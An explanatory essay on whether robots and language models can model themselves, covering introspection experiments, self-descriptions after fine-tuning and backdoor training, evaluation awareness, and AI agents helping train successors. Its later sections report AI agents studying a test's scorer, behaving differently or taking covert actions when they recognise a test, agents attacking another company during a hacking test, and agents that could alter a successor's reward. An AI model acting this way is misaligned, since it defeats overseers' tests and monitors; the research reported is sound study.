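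Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally how it would continue the sentence and then picking out the second letter. Blum, Winfield and Hafner's robot similarly ran its low-level controller's code inside a simulation. But a language model that has to answer immediately can simulate only a short response. The trained models couldn't predict the length of their own answers or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

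The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was correct 76.5 percent of the time. Apparently another model can learn this habit from examples just as well as Llama can.

Self-simulation doesn't require a model of oneself. A calculator could find the second digit of 9 × 4 by working out 36, without representing anything about calculators. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but for introspection they also require a second-order representation, which is about another of the model's internal states, such as "I arrived at this answer by guessing."

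*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither has access to its own states. Binder and colleagues tested prediction in both directions, which rules out a general difference in ability as the explanation, but not differences of this kind.

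That paper compared what models say about grammar with the probabilities they assign to the same sentences. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another model's. The answers showed no such advantage, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Newer results also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests on which leading models seem to have privileged access to their own behavior, without special training for it. *The Quine Test* (2026) compares a model's descriptions of itself with descriptions that an outside observer wrote from the same information. Both kinds got the same fidelity score, 0.798, when other models used them, so at least in that test, a model had no advantage in describing itself.

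### Inserting a concept

Researchers can test whether a model can detect something inside itself by putting something there and asking the model about it. Lindsey did this with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic published the study as *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and another version followed in 2026.

As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers of the network revise. To find a pattern for "bread," Lindsey recorded the activations $h_{\text{bread}}$ produced by the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average $\bar{h}$ for the same request with other words:

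$$v = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}$$

Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations in one layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The prompt text stayed the same, so the model couldn't identify the concept by reading it. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly.

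The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded about 20 percent of the time with 50 random words when the injection used the most favorable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. In one of its stranger failures, after an injection of "ocean," it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To check whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. It did not answer yes more often. The model might also claim to notice a thought so that it can talk about a concept such as bread. But when Lindsey told it to discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, it still detected injections 18 percent of the time. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without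 explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey started the model's answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread," and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. So the model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it produced something, and researchers can fool it by altering them.

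*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models whose weights anyone can download. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 percent of injections in one setting, with no false alarms. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect something in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not the researchers had injected anything. In a second family of models, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

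Gemma's low score is partly due to how its developers trained it to talk. When the researchers removed an internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate rose to 7.3 percent. They think training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that other models also deny an injection in their written answers, even though their internal scores for possible answers reflect it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to its own state.

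### What does the model detect?

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection was the only unusual thing that could happen, so a model would have passed the detection part just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B could tell an injection from a normal trial, much as Claude had, but they often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues gave them a third option for altered text, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

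Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) also found that the models they tested could detect that something had happened but couldn't reliably identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could detect injections. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. It would often be right, but it would contain no model of the reasoning that the alteration had disturbed. Such a rule may be good enough to protect a machine, as a thermal cutoff is for the walking robot. But naturalized induction also requires the reasoner to work out which of its conclusions it can still trust.

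Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easy an injection is to find. Their model read nine numbered sentences while they altered its activations during one of them, then said which one. They also trained a probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. They repeated the test at several stages in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, with guessing worth 11.1 percent:

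| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion pieces of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the activations already contained information about which sentence had received the injection, but the model could not report it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time. The injection leaves an obvious trace as it spreads through the network, and the model only has to learn to read that trace. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success at this task doesn't necessarily mean the model can inspect the rest of its computation.

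The model's score also depended heavily on the setup. When the researchers made the change six layers later, the released model found the sentence only 37.7 percent of the time. OLMo's base model did well at finding the sentence even though base models fail the yes-or-no version of the test, so neither result measures a single general ability.

### Hardware and settings

Injection is the closest these experiments come to a memory fault, because it changes the numbers the model computes with. But a real fault wouldn't produce the pattern for a concept such as "bread." Random patterns imitate a fault better, and Opus 4.1 was much worse at noticing them. It noticed none until they were about four times as strong as the usual concept patterns, and then it noticed only 9 out of 100. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) found that language models can learn to locate random noise in their activations.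 Rubin and colleagues report that this ability emerges during a model's first stage of training.

In all these cases, the researchers caused the disturbance and asked the model about it. No published experiment appears to test whether a language model can detect from its own activations that a chip is hot or failing. Heat would be especially hard to detect this way, because a hot chip that slows down usually still computes the same numbers, so the network's activations are the same as on a cool chip. A model that can run commands on its computer could read the chip's temperature, but it would be relying on a sensor, as the walking robot does.

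A little more evidence concerns a software setting that happens to be called temperature, although it has nothing to do with heat. A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, the chance of choosing the first is 88 percent at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5 and 73 percent at 2.

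In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a later test in which a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, did just as well. This makes sense because the software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores. The setting can therefore affect the network only through the words the software picks, which anyone can read.

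### What training leaves behind

The walking robot's learner keeps changing its parameters while the robot walks, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. The model can still adapt during a conversation because earlier text affects its later answers, but this changes its activations, not its weights. Its information about its own learning is therefore mostly about past training, and it loses little by not predicting its next weight update.

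A large language model can access some of its training history. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code, without telling them what the habit was. The models could then describe it with statements like "The code I write is insecure."

This wouldn't count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which requires a fact that a second model could not work out even with access to the first model's training data. Another model could read the insecure code and describe the habit. The result is still useful evidence about learning, because the fine-tuned model did not have the examples in front of it when it answered. The training must therefore have changed its descriptions of itself as well as its code.

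*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarizes two related studies. In one, models that had become harmful through fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings shifted again when researchers corrected their behavior. In the other, models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, learned with extra training to describe the trigger even when it was absent. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that such self-descriptions are easy to induce but don't carry over between different kinds of behavior.

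Training a model to describe its own behavior can change that behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict how readily they agree with statements. The training greatly improved their predictions, but it also changed how readily they agreed. Comparing the predictions with the original behavior therefore makes the models look more self-aware than they are.

More encouragingly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain their own answers gave explanations that matched their current behavior better than their behavior before the training, even though the training examples were based on the earlier behavior. This held for all five models tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Since the training examples stayed the same, the new explanations must have depended partly on whatever now produced the answers.

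### Recognizing tests and studying the scorer

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They study it because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only while being tested. A model can recognize a test from the prompt alone, without access to its own internal states. For example, a prompt about a fictional company with a conveniently unlocked filing cabinet resembles other tests, and language models have been trained on text that includes many of them.

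Whether this awareness changes behavior is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments with conflicting results:

- Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem (2025) changed the strength of models' internal representation of being in a test. This affected safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.
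- Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning. This changed how often it took covert actions.
- Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to open models and found small effects at most on their answers.
- Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge about evaluations from training may make a model behave more safely even when its reasoning never mentions a test.

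The last result complicates measuring awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Researchers can get around this by using a model that adds type hints (optional labels in computer code) when it recognizes a test. They can then look for cases where the hints appear but the reasoning doesn't mention a test.

Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy needed many rounds of trial and error to learn to wait until it had passed inspection before cheating. A language model might be able to work this out the first time it encounters an inspection, because it was trained on text about inspections.

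Language models can also investigate how a test scores them. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked another company during a hacking test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR inferred that the agents were trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

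An agent that writes software can treat its scorer as another program to read, run and test. The robot arm that planned with a model of its camera and image program had the same kind of knowledge, but engineers had to build that model. A language model can build such a model during the task from what it already knows about software.

However, an evaluation's score is a training reward only if developers later use it to change the model's weights. An agent can therefore study a scorer closely without representing the reward process that shaped the agent itself, which usually ended before anyone started using the model. A model may also describe a scoring problem accurately without changing its behavior, as GPT-5-mini did in the boat race.

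### Working on the next model

Language models now help train new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level on a six-level scale and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at that level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

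Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, which outsiders can't check. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on the patchy information that companies choose to release. Some public tests are consistent with the figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites one in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

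An agent that works on training code can read the data, the program that calculates the reward and the rule that updates the weights. It can also run a small version of the training and observe the results. No robot in this comparison has such detailed information about a learning process. But the code trains another model, and the agent's own weights normally stay the same while it works. What it learns about the new model may apply to itself if the two have similar designs and training, but it would have to infer this, as an outside engineer would.

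An agent with permission to edit training code may be able to change the reward program for its successor. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Anthropic said that a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month.

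## Which lessons from robot self-models carry over to advanced AI?

An AI agent that works on training code has to predict how a learner will change. Roboticists have spent twenty years getting machines to predict their own behavior, and their work may help, but they developed those methods for robot arms and legs, which are unusually easy to model.

### Why a body is easier to model than a learner

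Four conditions helped robot self-modeling succeed:

- The body doesn't change because the robot is modeling it. An arm stays the same length whatever its self-model predicts.
- Something outside the model can observe the body. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) describes an arm moving inside a circle of five cameras.
- The robot survives its errors. Hod Lipson says in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019) that his lab's arm moved at random for more than 30 hours. A wrong guess about where its gripper would end up did no damage.
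- The body is far simpler than the computer that models it. Lipson thinks his lab succeeded partly because the arm had only four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. A humanoid with 800 might have been too complicated for the AI of 2019.

A learner that models itself can lose all four. For example, its forecasts can change what it does. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

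A less hostile case can also go wrong. Suppose a robot forecasts each morning that it will fall $f$ times that day, and it practices more when the forecast is higher. The practice wears off overnight, and the expected number of falls is

$$12 - c f$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the robot responds to its forecast. It uses each day's result as the next day's forecast. If $c$ is 0.5, a forecast of 12 leads to 6 falls, then 9, then 7.5, and the forecasts settle at 8, which is correct. If $c$ is 2, a forecast of 5 leads to 2 falls, then 8, then none. After that the robot alternates between 12 falls and none. A forecast of 4 would be correct, but the robot never finds it.

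Size is a problem too. A linear model that predicts each of a learner's 1,000 weights from all the current ones needs a million coefficients. If those coefficients are also part of the learner, it has a million more numbers to predict. The rule that updates the weights may take only a few lines of code, but the learner can't run it ahead of time without data it hasn't received yet.

Software does have one advantage over a body, which is that engineers can copy it. A saved copy on another computer restores most of the conditions:

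| Condition | Robot arm | Learner modeling itself as it runs | Saved copy on another computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling leaves it unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |
| Something else can observe it | Yes, with cameras | Only if another machine keeps records | Yes |
| Errors are survivable | Usually | Not if they damage the learner | Yes, engineers can restore it |
| Far simpler than its modeler | Yes | No | Only if the modeler is much larger |

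However, the copy goes out of date when the original learns something new. It also runs on different hardware, so it can't reveal a fault in the original's chip.

### Competing models and useful experiments

The 2006 robot kept 15 candidate models of its body and chose actions for which the models made different predictions. An advanced AI can also keep several models of itself, but it should be more careful than the robot about trusting the one that predicts best.

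Suppose a learner has two models of its skill at some kind of problem. One model puts the learner's success rate at 75 percent and the other at 25 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent. Each success triples the odds in favor of the first model, and each failure cuts them to a third. After 100 problems, successes and failures typically differ by about 10. The learner will then favor one of the models by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, although both are wrong. With enough further problems, the odds will reverse repeatedly.

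Demski and Garrabrant note that a reasoner can oscillate endlessly when the true world is not among its hypotheses, but that its predictions are more reliable than its beliefs. If the two models start equally likely, their weighted average never falls more than 1 point behind the better one on Solomonoff's logarithmic score. The lesson therefore carries over with changes. Several self-models can improve a learner's predictions, but near-certainty about one of them doesn't show that it is right. The 2006 robot had less of this problem because its true body plan was among the possibilities it could search.

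The method of choosing experiments on which the self-models disagree also needs changes, because an experiment can alter a system that learns from it. A robot can press down with a leg without changing the leg's length. But if two self-models disagree about whether learning from 100 falls on ice will make the robot worse at walking on grass, testing this on the robot itself could cause the very harm that one of them predicts. Running the same training on a copy avoids harming the original.

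However, an experiment's result may not apply to ordinary behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that occasionally acts at random to learn what its options lead to. It applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook one random theft as an anomaly, so the experiment would make stealing look profitable, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy wouldn't get the job. Engineers who test a copy of a language model face a similar difficulty if the copy recognizes the test and behaves differently.

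### Prediction error as an alarm

When the researchers deformed the Columbia arm, its gripper ended up 16 centimeters from where the self-model predicted, instead of the usual 4 or less. This jump in error was enough for the arm to detect the damage before identifying what had changed. Lipson says the arm then corrected its model with about a tenth of the original period of random movement.

A learner is supposed to change, so an unexpected answer may mean only that it has learned something. Engineers could ask it the same 100 questions every week and keep its old answers on a separate computer. If ordinary training changes about 5 answers a week, a change in 30 would be worth investigating. For this lesson to carry over, the alarm has to allow for normal learning, and the records have to be kept where a fault in the learner can't affect them.

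Even then, the alarm covers only what the questions test, so a bad memory cell that affects none of the 100 answers will go unnoticed. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The Columbia arm could, as Lipson puts it, open its eyes and look at its hand, but 30 changed answers could come from a bad batch of training data or from a failing chip.

### Does self-modeling help more as a machine gets more complex?

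A self-model is most useful when it is separate from any particular task. A robot arm's elbow bends the same way whether the arm is writing or picking up a ball, so one model works for both. Robert Kwiatkowski, Yuhang Hu, Boyuan Chen and Hod Lipson argue in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* that this separation is more valuable for more complex bodies.

As in Kwiatkowski and Lipson's 2019 work, a reinforcement learning program practiced inside a self-model. The researchers compared it with one that learned directly from the same amount of data, using six simulated robots with different numbers of degrees of freedom. With 1,000 recorded states, a straight line relating a robot's degrees of freedom to its percentage gain from self-modeling accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the gains (R-squared of 0.90).

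Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot with three motors per leg. With 6,000 recorded states, self-modeling improved its performance by 3,000 percent, which was within the range they expected from the simulations. But the robot trained without a self-model never walked forward, and a percentage gain can be very large when the baseline is close to zero.

The study also used only six robots. If the calculation used one average per robot, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for R-squared of about 0.36 to 0.99. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that complexity alone could explain 90 percent of the improvement, but their robots also differed in shape, which may have affected how hard each one was to control. The result is good evidence that the benefit rises with complexity across these robots, but weaker evidence that complexity causes the rise.

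The study gives no direct evidence about modeling a learner. "Complexity" in the study refers to mechanical joints, and the researchers used the same small policy network for every robot. A robot with more joints gives the same computer a larger body to model. If a learner models itself, making it larger enlarges both the modeler and the thing modeled. The experiment never varied the two together.

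The separation fails for a learner, because the task it trains on changes the learner. If engineers train one copy on writing and another on walking, the two will soon have different weights and respond differently to new data. A model of the learner therefore needs the future training data as an input. Separation still works for parts of the substrate. For example, a model of how fast a chip heats up for a given amount of computing applies to both writing and walking.

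### Accepting a coarse model

The lesson that carries over best is to accept a coarse self-model. The Columbia arm managed well with one as long as it could correct its position along the way. A learner can't hold a complete model of itself, and it often doesn't need one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of driving in a new city, where you plan the route in advance but not each step, because you trust yourself to work out the details later.

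This kind of trust is hard to justify formally. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning, it runs into problems with Löb's theorem. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it runs into what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. For example, a robot might put off replacing a worn motor because it predicts that it will do it tomorrow. If it makes the same prediction every day, it never replaces the motor.

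The safety of a coarse self-model also depends on the feedback that corrects it. The robot arm could miss by four centimeters and try again. But a learner that is usually right about its own updates could still approve one that damages its ability to notice mistakes, and later feedback would then not help. Engineers can reduce this risk by saving a version of the learner before each update and letting a separate system decide when to restore it.

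### From bodies to minds

Lipson starts from the idea that self-awareness is the ability to simulate oneself. Self-awareness then comes in degrees, depending on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. Researchers can measure both, and they can compare a learned self-model with one that engineers wrote by hand. Lipson prefers this approach to starting with human consciousness, the most complicated case, where he thinks philosophers have made little progress in a thousand years.

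Lipson told Quanta Magazine that modeling the body and modeling the mind are "all the same thing," though he called this a hypothesis. He also said it takes "a leap of faith" to believe the work will lead to human-level thinking. Zagal and Lipson's robot with two controllers gives the hypothesis some support, since one controller learned to predict the other from a few trials.

In Columbia Engineering's February 2025 announcement, *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Lipson argued that people can't keep repairing and adjusting robots, so robots must learn to take care of themselves. He also suggested that a robot able to picture its own future could learn to do anything. But the experiment being announced was about a robot's shape and movement.

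Lipson told Quanta that he works with robots because a system that simulates itself needs inputs, outputs and a boundary around the "self," and a robot naturally has all of these. That boundary is close to the Cartesian boundary, which a learner that models its own computation can't take for granted, so the next step is difficult. Aeon's *Why the best way to understand the self* argues that the human sense of self depends on having a body, so a disembodied AI could never have one like ours. This would be a reason to study selves in robots, but it leaves open whether methods for modeling bodies also work on learners.

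Researchers could test Lipson's hypothesis by adapting the degrees-of-freedom study to learners. They would keep the robot's body fixed, increase the size of the learner and measure how much the robot gains by modeling the learner. If the gain stayed near zero or shrank as the learner grew, that would count against the hypothesis.

Success would also bring risks. According to Evarts, Kwiatkowski and Lipson warned in 2019 that self-awareness makes systems more resilient but "also implies some loss of control." In *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans*, Riddle (April 2026) reported that experts had the same worry and were asking how risky it is to put robots in charge of their own learning.

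### Learning it from data

Perhaps capable learners will pick up whatever self-knowledge they need without a special theory, as people do. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution built human brains by brute force, without understanding any of these problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accept that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds.

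Machine learning has since added to this case. Language models can describe habits they acquired in training, and Anthropic's September 2026 figures suggest that they already do a substantial share of the work of building new models. Their developers didn't have to solve naturalized induction first. In addition, the proofs that a reasoner can't contain itself apply to reasoners that compute whole worlds exactly, which no practical learner tries to do.

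The main weakness of this view is the anvil problem, because data comes only from events that some learner survived. A model can learn from training that chips overheat, but it may not learn how its own reasoning would go wrong on a failing chip.

Researchers could test the view that data is enough by giving a model the hardware and training logs of its own system and asking it to predict the system's next failures. An outside program would make predictions from the same logs. If models kept doing worse than the outside program at predicting faults in their own reasoning, even as they improved at everything else, that would count against that view.

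### Why theorists want a theory first

Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing can't justify trusting a system smarter than people when the stakes are high, because it will encounter situations its designers never imagined. Designers also need to know exactly what problem the system should solve and why its methods solve it. Theorists can work on specifying the problem now, but explaining why the methods solve it has to wait until such a system exists.

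Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations of this ideal player. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

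Demski and Garrabrant show that such a reasoner can choose badly even when it knows everything relevant. Suppose an agent that knows its own code can take $5 or $10. It takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 leads to more money. Now consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If the agent could prove this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10, since in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of the statement would make it true. The agent can prove this fact about the statement, and by Löb's theorem, that means it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

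Uncertainty about hardware doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines what a damaged agent would do there and expects a terrible outcome. It may keep going left for that reason alone, even if the path on the right is better. Adding hardware to a self-model can therefore make decisions worse if the agent has no good way to reason about actions it doesn't expect to take.

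Demski and Garrabrant also give a reason to doubt that testing can replace theory. Suppose we need a program that only ever prints 1, and we can't understand its code. A program that prints a million 1s and then a 0 will pass the first million tests. Changing the million to a trillion adds six digits to the program, but the tests then have to run a million times longer to reach the 0. In the worst case, the testing time needed grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

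"Embedded Agency" doesn't claim that future AI systems will actually take $5 when they could have $10, and most of its research problems aren't meant to correspond to particular failures. Its concern is that today's basic concepts of agency don't fit agents inside the world, and that developers who rely on them will be in a bad position. This concern is reasonable but hard to refute, because it doesn't predict which systems will fail or how. It would be much weaker if developers built very capable systems with today's concepts and those systems stayed reliable through hardware faults, retraining and determined attempts to break them.

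The disagreement with the learn-from-data view is narrower than it looks, because a machine could learn a great deal about itself from data while its designers still could not tell when that knowledge would fail. Soares and Fallenstein expect something like this, since they think systems built from poorly understood heuristics might become superintelligent but are unlikely to serve human interests.

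### Doubts from inside the program

Jessica Taylor led an agenda on using very advanced machine learning systems safely at MIRI, the institute behind much of this theory. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) divided the agenda into eight research areas. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), she explained why she had stopped. Progress had been slow, mostly because the problems were very hard. The group had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong sense of how to solve them.

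This was a different agenda from Soares and Fallenstein's, and Taylor thought theirs had gone better. She listed progress on three of its topics: reasoning about unfinished calculations, decision theory, and trust in more intelligent successors. Soares and Fallenstein had grouped these with a fourth topic, realistic world-models, which includes naturalized induction. Taylor didn't list that topic, although the reflective oracles she mentioned under other headings also bear on it.

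Her broader doubts do apply to the theory program. She had come to believe that some of the essential problems are philosophically as well as mathematically hard, so formalizing today's ideas will fail because the ideas are confused. She also thought every agenda she knew of either contained "impossible" problems or ignored large parts of the subject. She still considered the agendas useful for learning to think about AI safety, but expected any overall solution to come from perspectives that didn't exist yet.

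Newer theories such as infra-Bayesian physicalism and Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents could be early examples of such perspectives. They are real progress in defining the problem, but nobody has used them to show that a working system is reliable. Doing so with existing concepts would count against Taylor's view that the field needs new ones.
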